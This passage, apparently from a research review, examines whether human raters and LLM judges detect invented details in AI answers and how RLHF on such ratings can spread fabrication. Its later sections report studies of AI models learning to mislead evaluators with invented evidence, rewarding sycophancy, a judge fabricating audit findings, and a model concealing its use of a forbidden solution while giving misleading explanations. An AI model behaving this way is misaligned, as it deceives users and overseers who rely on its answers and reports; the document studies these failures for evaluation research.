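The researchers found that the cautious texts were the most accurate and the assertive ones the least, partly because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' reports suggested the opposite order. Instructions to use simple or complex language made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

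When the researchers mixed in answers that belonged to a different request, these raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97 percent of the time, so they were not clicking at random. But they agreed with each other least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which anyone can spot without looking anything up.

The researchers' own figures are rough. With 300 texts spread over five styles, or about 60 per style, each percentage in the last column comes from only around 7 to 15 flawed texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The overall rates don't show which texts the crowdworkers flagged, and if some flags were false alarms, the crowdworkers caught even fewer real errors than the table suggests.

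For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice or only makes people less willing to report them, a question that Park's study of moral verdicts left open.

Assertive texts also tended to get higher overall scores, with a strong correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores, since a good answer may come across as more assertive.

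### A halo effect in one direction

Raters also judged answers that belonged to a different request. Such an answer can be useless without being false, like an accurate description of a kettle given to someone who asked how to make sloe gin. Hosking's instructions told raters to accept correct information as factual even if it had nothing to do with the request. Yet raters marked these off-topic answers as less factual than answers that matched the request, and as more likely to contradict themselves. They didn't mark them as more repetitive or more badly formatted.

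This looks like a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people judge separate qualities. An off-topic answer makes a bad impression, so a rater expects it to have other faults. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form this impression early and unconsciously. It may matter most for faults that are hard to check. Raters can see repetition and bad formatting on the page, but they usually can't see a factual error, so they have more reason to guess.

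Some raters may instead have misunderstood the question, taking "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong as an answer to this request". A description of a kettle would be incorrect in that sense. But this wouldn't explain why they also thought the off-topic answers contradicted themselves.

The result shows only a negative halo effect, in which a bad impression made the facts in an answer look worse. It doesn't follow that a correct main claim makes false details look better, and the two effects needn't be equally strong. Collins and colleagues, for example, found signs that unexpected claims hurt a speaker's credibility more than expected ones help it.

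The off-topic answers also differed from the others in relevance, not in whether their main claim was true. Park's comparison of correct and incorrect verdicts is closer to our question. Readers who saw a correct verdict were less likely to report an invented detail, as we would expect from a positive halo effect.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation makes an answer look checked, but a rater has to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions on a public website. Each person saw answers from two anonymous AI models with web search and could vote for the better one.

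The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from paired contests. With one feature of the answers added, it looks like this:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here *s* is the general strength of each model, *x* is the scaled difference between the two answers in a feature, such as the number of citations, and *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If *β* is zero, the feature makes no difference. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209, so people tended to prefer answers that cited more sources.

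For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model read the cited pages and judge whether each supported the claim attached to it. *β* was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, which neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

That difference is small. When two models are equally strong, answer A wins 57.1 percent of the time if it has a one-unit advantage in supporting citations on the scale of *x*, and 56.8 percent of the time if it has the same advantage in irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

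When an answer cites a page that doesn't support its claim, the claim may still be true, but the citation is a false detail because it presents the page as support. There is no sign in these users' votes that they noticed.

Answers with more citations may also be more thorough, so we can't tell from the votes whether the citations themselves persuaded people. We also don't know how well the result applies to paid raters, because these voters were volunteers who wanted an answer, and nobody had asked them to check anything.

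Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, seem to contradict the finding that people like more citations. They analysed choices between AI answers to scientific questions, made by researchers and doctoral-level annotators who had access to the cited sources. These are the changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on each feature grows by one standard deviation:

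| Feature | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

Experts may be harder to impress, but the two studies also counted different things. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the total number of citations while holding constant their diversity, meaning how widely they are spread over different sources. A higher total in their study will therefore often mean that the answer cites the same sources repeatedly. In *Search Arena*, a higher count meant more sources. People could well like additional sources and dislike repeated citations of the same one, in which case the two findings conflict little.

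Hou's study is also correlational, and it didn't test whether the citations supported the claims. The mismatches occur when the text cites a number that is missing from the reference list, or when the list has an entry that the text never cites. Readers can see these mismatches without opening a source, and the annotators preferred answers without them. Still, raters seem to penalise faulty citations when the fault is visible on the page.

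Hou and colleagues tested four LLM judges on the same questions. When the researchers put wrong publication years in the reference lists or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 percentage points. It fell by only 2 to 4 points when the researchers swapped the web links between entries so that each title had the wrong address, but none of the judges could open the links.

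### Errors in texts that raters had approved

Researchers can also find out what raters miss by rechecking their work. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked a collection of news summaries that earlier annotators had compared with the original articles and labelled consistent or inconsistent. The researchers illustrate the task with a summary that says Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39 and landed on the Moon on 16 July 1969. The source text says that Armstrong was 38, the launch was on 16 July and the landing came four days later.

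The researchers rechecked 500 summaries that the annotators had labelled consistent. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. They found errors in 128 summaries, or about one in four. They kept another 284 in the collection as consistent and apparently dropped the remaining 88 because they couldn't decide.

This number is striking because the annotators had the article in front of them and didn't need to search for anything. However, "error" here includes anything the article doesn't support, even if it is true. If the article gave only a footballer's surname, a summary that added his correct first name would count as an error. So the figure doesn't mean that one approved summary in four contained a false statement. The original annotators were also producing feedback to help improve the summaries, and for that purpose they didn't need to find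 every error.

Language models had particular trouble detecting true additions. GPT-4o often missed them, apparently because they agreed with what it had learned in training. When the researchers replaced the true additions it had missed with similar false ones, such as the wrong British city, it caught 88 percent of the replacements.

Similar problems affect the data that researchers use to test LLM judges. In two collections of questions about images, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports many cases where human annotators had chosen the wrong answer as the better one. The researchers had to correct the labels before using them to grade the judges.

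The fact-check by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale comes closest to ordinary use, but it is tiny. They drew 50 conversations at random from PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries talking to AI models and choosing between their replies. Most of the conversations were about advice, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Typical errors were slightly wrong figures and invented book titles attributed to real authors.

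In two of the nine cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. We also can't tell whether these users overlooked the mistakes or preferred the answer for some other reason. They probably cared about the truth, though. When PRISM asked 1,500 people to describe how an AI should behave, 49 percent mentioned truthfulness, more than any other quality.

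Users' prior knowledge made a large difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, got accurate answers and dismissed them as propaganda.

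## Can answers be rated so that errors of detail count?

Raters' overall scores often don't reflect invented details, so researchers have tried scoring each claim separately, giving raters stricter rules, and asking them to mark the words that are wrong. They have also used AI models to help or replace raters.

### Scoring one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim scoring follows much the same steps as the fact-checking program that Findeis and colleagues built for their judge: a language model splits an answer into atomic claims and rewrites them to stand alone, and a program looks for evidence. The share of claims that the evidence supports, usually called factual precision, is

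$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

where *S* is the number of claims with support and *N* the number without.

FActScore introduced this method in 2023 and applied it to short biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods. SAFE, from 2024, added a measure of coverage. The user chooses a number *K* of supported facts that a full answer should contain, and an answer with *K* or more gets full marks for coverage. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims.

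A perfect checker would score the sample answer about tests that reward guessing at 67 percent. The score would be 50 percent if the splitting model divided the statement about the 212 students into three.

The rewriting step can change whether a claim is rated true. "They also ran a trial with 212 students" is false because "they" refers to Kalai and his co-authors. If it is rewritten as "A trial had 212 students", it is probably true of some trial, and a search might find one. *VetScore* (2026), a scoring method for veterinary answers, examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. The problems had little effect on the scores.

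*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones. If the evidence refutes any part of a sentence, the whole sentence counts as false. This suits answers that put a false detail in the same sentence as a correct gist. An example is "As a trial with 212 students showed, people guess more when a blank scores nothing." If the gist is right but the evidence refutes the detail about the trial, claim-by-claim scoring gives the sentence partial credit, whereas checking it whole gives it none.

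Invented sources are harder to rate than wrong dates. A search can contradict a wrong date, but a search for Marlow and Teague's study would find nothing, as it might for a real but obscure study. The score then depends on how the method treats missing evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon used web search to check 5,477 claims that AI models had made while explaining their judgments of peer reviews. It found support for 5,192, contradicting evidence for 161 and too little evidence for 61. It called the other 63 impossible to assess. The supported share is 95.9 percent if those 63 are excluded and 94.8 percent if they are included. The difference is small here, but a method that excludes claims it can't assess could also exclude an invented study. Argon had also written nearly a third of the claims in the pool from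 which these came, so it was partly checking its own work.

Checkers make mistakes too. Islam and colleagues found that their model graded single facts correctly 92 to 94 percent of the time. People don't necessarily do better. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on only 73 percent of them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with each student about 77 percent of the time.

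These error rates matter a lot when most details are right. Suppose that 95 percent of details are right and that a checker judges both true and false details correctly 94 percent of the time. The share of its warnings that point to a real error is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.94}{0.05 \times 0.94 + 0.95 \times 0.06} \approx 0.45$$

More than half of the warnings would be false alarms. If 99 percent of details were right, about 86 percent of them would be.

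Checking claims is cheap if the evidence is already at hand. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), model requests for checking 27,751 medical claims cost about $150, or half a cent per claim. At that price, checking 24 details in a pair of answers would cost about 13 cents, well below the £0.30 that Hosking's raters earned for reading a pair. Checking costs more when it requires web searches. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that an article that costs about 0.1 cents to generate with the cheapest models costs over 20 cents to check. Across all the models it tested, searches made up roughly two thirds of the checking cost.

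### What an average hides

Averaging over claims makes a serious error look small. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then had it falsify the most important fact in each answer while changing little else. In one case, it made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 83 to 77 percent. That is roughly the expected drop, since these answers contained about 22 claims each and one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points.

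A model can also raise its score by padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could easily score over 80 percent. SAFE's measure of coverage doesn't prevent this, because each added truism counts as another supported fact.

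Their remedy is a filter that decides which claims count. It starts from a list *H* of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim *c* the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is nearly certain given *H* has a weight close to zero. The filter then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. This removes truisms and repetitions, but the score is still an average, so an invented study lowers it no more than any other false claim does.

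Wanner and colleagues scored answers by counting only the claims that a language model labels as vital to the question. When the key fact was false, the score fell from 73 to 49 percent on questions with a single right answer. Their stricter rule, which fails an answer if any vital claim lacks support, failed 90 percent of the falsified answers but also 45 percent of the unaltered ones. Not all of the failures among unaltered answers are false alarms, because GPT-4o wrote those answers and some of them probably already contained errors.

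For invented details, counting only vital claims makes things worse. Nobody needs Marlow and Teague to find out whether tests reward guessing, so their study would probably not be labelled vital. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses a milder version that keeps every claim but gives important ones more weight, and this too would favour the sample answer. Here is how the answer would do under different rules, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes:

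| Scoring rule | Result for the sample answer |
|---|---|
| Six atomic claims | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| The same, with the statement about students split in three | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Five whole sentences | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Six atomic claims plus six truisms | 10 of 12, or 83% |
| The gist counts three times as much as each detail | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Only the gist counts | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Any fabricated detail fails the answer | Fail |

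*VetScore* weights claims by the harm they could do if wrong. An invented drug dose should therefore count heavily, but an invented citation for a correct dose might still count for little.

Reporting the gist and the details separately would be more informative. The sample answer has a correct gist, three correct details and two fabricated ones. Adding truisms to an answer can't reduce the number of fabricated details. Labels like those of Wanner and colleagues could be used for much of the sorting into gist and details.

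### Rules that put fabrication first

Developers can also tell raters how much weight to give invented details. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, which compared models trained to follow a framework of Islamic ethics. Their guidelines rank factual correctness first among six criteria and list critical errors that "typically outweigh otherwise positive qualities", including invented quotations, references, studies and statistics. Under this rule, raters should normally prefer a plain statement of the sample answer's gist to the sample answer itself.

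Raters could also choose "both fail" when both answers had serious faults. Ordinary preference data can't record this, because a rater who sees two answers with invented studies still has to prefer one or call a tie.

Three senior scholars each made 450 comparisons under these guidelines, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In one set of 150 comparisons, one scholar chose "both fail" 29 percent of the time and another less than 1 percent. The scholars were also judging ethical and theological reasoning, on which experts can reasonably differ, so the kappa doesn't show how well they would agree about fabrications alone.

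Longer answers also won more often, but Sencar and colleagues note that the framework called for fuller explanations, so the raters may not have favored length itself. The guidelines include no step for looking up a reference, and a rule against invented studies has no effect if the rater believes the study exists.

LLM judges can follow written rules too, but the rules have to suit the answers. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge picks the best of several answers. On its factual questions, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 69 percent of the time without special instructions. Its accuracy fell to 65 percent when it first wrote a list of criteria for each question.

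One reason is that the model wrote the criteria before it received the answers. Criteria based only on the question about guessing can't include a check on a trial with 212 students, because the question doesn't mention such a trial.

Yue and colleagues did better with instructions that apply to a whole subject area. A model drafted several procedures for comparing answers, tested them on 100 examples, kept the best and added general principles. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as the judge, picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, a large gain for a method that requires no retraining.

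### Marking the wrong words

An overall score doesn't show which detail was wrong, so some researchers ask people to mark the error itself. People can agree that an error exists and still mark different words. Suppose one rater of the sample answer marks "212 students" and another marks "a trial with 212 students". A common measure of agreement divides the number of characters that both marked by the number that either marked. Here the result is 12/25, or 0.48, even though both raters caught the same fabricated detail.

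*Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators often mark a whole phrase that contains the error, and gives examples from Mu-SHROOM, the collection that Liu and colleagues used in their study of rewriting. A program that marks only the wrong word can therefore get a low score for being more precise than the annotators.

Agreement can be much higher. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, experts and reviewers had an average overlap of 0.83, and a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained any error. But the reviewers seem to have checked the experts' marks rather than marking a clean text, which makes agreement easier. They may also have overlooked errors that the experts had missed.

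Marking errors works best for a wrong date or name, where a few words are false and the rest of the sentence is true. If a whole study is invented, the whole sentence is the error.

Language models also have trouble locating the wrong words in a text, especially swapped names and terms. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o located the error in 66 percent of negated scientific statements, but in only 47 percent of statements where one term had been replaced with another. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 69 and 13 percent. Invented details are usually plausible substitutes, so models will probably have trouble detecting them too.

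### Help from AI critics

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws in the summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to critique code. These models caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

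In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports about their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, including some with invented references. The specialists got only 60.8 percent of the hidden tests right, even though they knew they had to pass them to receive full pay.

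That result is worse than it sounds, because four in five of the hidden claims were false. Even if the specialists had wrongly rejected every true claim, they would still have accepted about a quarter of the false ones. If they were equally accurate on true and false claims, they accepted 39 percent of the false ones.

The researchers then had AI models check the same claims. When a model disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 percent. Some of the gain may come from people reviewing the same claims again. The method also can't catch a false claim that both the specialist and the model have accepted, because nobody reconsiders it.

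AI help can also save time. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers with and without an AI system that checks a paper's claims. They found 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with the system, and 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. With Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, they found 7.1 in 34 minutes. The claim-checking system's model requests cost about $3.20 per paper, which is cheap for peer review but far too expensive for checking a pair of chatbot answers.

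A simpler aid is to colour the text by how likely it is to be correct. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees AI answers next to a source text. The most popular design coloured every phrase on a scale from red (false) to green (true). People said this design made answers easier to check than plain text, but the difference was significant in only one of the two experiments. In the second experiment, showing a number next to every word made checking seem harder.

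The colours also raised trust, from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment, although about half of the answer was false. Do and colleagues suggest that people trusted the system more when it correctly flagged errors they had already noticed. The few people who at first thought the answer was accurate trusted it less once they saw the colours.

Nobody in these experiments had to find errors, so the ratings don't show whether the colours helped people catch more of them. The colours were also based on errors the researchers had planted, whereas a real checker will sometimes colour an invented detail green and give the reader a new reason to believe it.

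### What LLM judges miss

In 2024, the leading LLM judges were poor at noticing small errors. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, took good answers to questions in Korean and had a person plant a false statement in each. Three reviewers then judged whether the altered passages were true. The researchers dropped 34 of the 88 answers because the reviewers couldn't identify the error, even though they were checking the passage that contained it.

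That left 54 answers with errors that all three reviewers recognised. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated these answers one at a time, their comments identified the following errors:

| Size of the change | Answers | Found by GPT-4o | Found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| A paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The judges did better when they saw each flawed answer beside the original. GPT-4o picked the original 67 percent of the time and Claude 69 percent. But GPT-4o named the real error in only 26 cases, so at least ten of its 36 correct choices came without the right reason. It made up a reason for its choice in 13 cases, and Claude did so in 16. Two reward models picked the original only 39 and 43 percent of the time. With 54 pairs, those rates could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the models could detect the errors.

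Newer judges do much better when they have a source to compare with. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges from OpenAI, xAI and Google caught 78 to 91 percent of the false claims that the researchers had induced in source-based answers, and 78 to 94 percent of the judges' warnings were correct. Most of the apparent false alarms were about responses that pointed out a conflict in the evidence or declined to answer, so a judge like this could penalise a model for being careful.

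Asking for one overall judgment may still be a weak method. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested scoring methods on answers with increasing amounts of planted error. LLM judges generally tracked the errors less well than the other methods.

Giving a judge the source can matter more than which judge is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it.

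In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it found that one included a price per square foot.

A judge given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source found 98 percent of the errors that it found with the full source. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced unfounded complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per sound answer.

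These results apply to answers based on a known document. When a model answers from memory and invents a study, there is no document to give the judge, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or search the web, as the one in the experiment by Findeis and colleagues did.

An LLM judge can also fabricate the results of its check. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typos, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 21 of 36 in the first 12 papers, but only 4 of 144 in a larger test with 48 papers. In the larger test, it reported phrases that appeared in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them.

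Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse under a larger workload, but the evidence for that is weak. The larger test used batches of eight papers, only one more than an earlier batch on which the model had done well. The researchers also gave the model web links instead of the text. They acknowledge that it may have failed to open the papers and made up findings instead of saying so. They ran each test only once, with one model.

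A program could have rejected these findings by searching the papers for the quoted words. The same test would catch a critic that misquotes an answer, but not one that quotes it correctly and then invents a reason why the quoted words are wrong.

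## What do these ratings teach a model in training?

A rater who doesn't notice that the trial with 212 students was invented has misjudged one answer. If a developer trains a model on thousands of such judgments, the model may learn to cite trials whether or not they took place. How likely this is depends on how often raters catch invented details and on what else the developer rewards.

### From choices to rewards

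Preference data record only which answer won, but training requires a score for each answer. Developers usually get these scores from the Bradley-Terry model, which Miroyan and colleagues used to analyse the votes in *Search Arena*. Here it gives each answer a reward *r*, and only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If B's reward is higher by 1, B has a 73 percent chance of winning. The developer trains the reward model to produce the rewards that best fit the recorded choices. If B beats A in 54 percent of many comparisons, the best fit puts B's reward ahead by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16, whatever the raters' reasons for preferring B.

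### How often raters must catch an invention

Suppose answer A gives the gist of the sample answer and its true details, and answer B is the same answer plus the trial with 212 students. A rater who catches the invention picks B 10 percent of the time. One who misses it thinks B has better evidence and picks it 65 percent of the time. If raters catch the invention with probability *d*, then

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = 0.10\,d + 0.65\,(1-d)$$

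At a detection rate of 20 percent, B wins 54 percent of comparisons and earns the higher reward, even though the raters who noticed the fabrication nearly always chose A. The two answers win equally often when the detection rate, *d*, is 0.15/0.55, or about 27 percent.

All three inputs are assumptions. The best evidence on detection is an experiment by Findeis and colleagues, in which raters seemed to notice an error in about 44 percent of their judgments but caught only about a quarter of individual errors. At a detection rate of 44 percent, B would win 41 percent of comparisons and earn the lower reward. At 25 percent, it would win 51 percent, so the measured rates fall on both sides of the break-even point. An invented study is probably harder to catch than the wrong names and numbers in that experiment.

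The 65 percent may be too high. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated each feature's effect with the others held equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If an unnoticed invention raised B's chance only to 56 percent, the break-even detection rate would fall to 13 percent. But an invented trial can make an answer longer, more specific and more authoritative, so its total effect could exceed that of any one feature.

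The 10 percent is the least certain figure. Some raters may notice that a trial is invented and still prefer the answer for other reasons. If raters picked B 30 percent of the time after noticing the invention, they would have to catch 43 percent of inventions to break even.

The calculation assumes that the reward model can recognise an invented trial. It may be unable to, even with better raters, because it usually has only the text of the question and the answer, where an invented trial can look exactly like a real one. It may then learn a single score for citing a trial, averaged over real and invented ones. Suppose 90 percent of cited trials are real and raters catch every invented one. Answers that cite a trial would still win 59.5 percent of comparisons (0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 10). Citing a trial would lower the reward only if more than 27 percent of cited trials were both invented and caught.

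### Why a small preference can grow

A lead of 0.16 sounds harmless, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a developer trains a model for reward while limiting how far it can move from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer *y* with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

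Here π₀ is the original model's probability, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the strength of the optimisation. A larger β lets the model move further from the original to gain reward.

Say that the original model gives answers A and B equally often. The table shows how often the trained model would give B, the answer with the invented trial:

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Raters catch 20% of inventions | Raters catch 44% of inventions |
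|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 41% |
| 5 | 69% | 13% |
| 10 | 83% | 2% |

The same procedure makes inventions more common in one column and nearly eliminates them in the other. The result also depends on how often the original model invents details. If it gave B only 5 percent of the time, strong optimisation (β = 10) with a 20 percent detection rate would raise that to 21 percent rather than 83.

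Average win rates can hide part of this. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins, because the Bradley-Terry model converts win rates into rewards unevenly. Suppose 85 percent of inventions are subtle and answers containing them win 60 percent of comparisons, while the other 15 percent are glaring and answers containing them win 5 percent. Answers with inventions then win 52 percent overall. But a 60 percent win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.4, and a 5 percent win rate to a disadvantage of 2.9, so the average reward for inventing is slightly negative.

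Very gentle training would therefore make inventions rarer. But at β = 1, each subtle invention becomes one and a half times as likely as before, relative to a clean answer, and each glaring one about a twentieth as likely. The total rate of invention rises. Developers who spot-checked such a model might well conclude that training had worked, because the inventions they could recognise would have almost disappeared.

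These results assume unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model. Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average than the ones that corrected the mistake.

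The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement when the reward favoured agreement and reduced it when the reward favoured correction. The test concerned false main claims, not invented details, but the theory covers any feature of an answer that raises its reward.

### Approval without accuracy

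Most experiments on flawed ratings concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants from 2023 or earlier, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the preference data they analysed, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

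In another experiment, they collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who believed one of them: a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the convincing false answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher in 45 percent of cases.

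A true gist without details therefore lost almost every time to a false gist with many details. Sharma and colleagues deliberately made the test severe by using a similar reward model to help pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts. The result shows how much elaboration can make up for falsehood, but ordinary false answers would win less often.

Training on these rewards had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. When the researchers instead chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

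A later study from Meta weakens the claim that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

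Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where the user was right, which is reassuring about raters but less so about training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. Similarly, most of the details in winning answers could be true, and the model may still learn to add a detail when it has no true one to give.

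### Training that made wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether training a model on human approval can make people worse at spotting its errors. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In another task, programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

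RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

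Invented evidence was part of the reason. The model made up evidence before training too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it became more persuasive after training. One evaluator approved an argument with invented figures about the economics of open-access publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Here the details lent credibility to a wrong gist. But if training can make invented evidence for a wrong answer more convincing, there is no obvious reason it couldn't do the same for a right one.

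However, the experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether the answer was correct. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

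When they gave both models the whole passage, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages short again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the whole passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but it does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original result.

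Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's information was limited by design, because real evaluators often lack information too. That is true of some rating work, but the design poorly represents training on a task where the developer has the passage and could easily supply it.

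The criticism helps explain invented details because it identifies when wrong answers can win approval. Wen's model lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information to notice the mistakes. Both are normal when a chatbot answers from memory about an obscure study. Wen's model had to choose an option, whereas a chatbot can leave the study out, but training will do little to encourage that if raters prefer answers that include one.

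In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show the same problem in answers with a correct main claim. They gave a model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. A reward model then picked the best of up to 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75 to 94 percent, while the share of responses that admitted to using the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The final answer was usually right, but the model's explanation of how it got there was often misleading.

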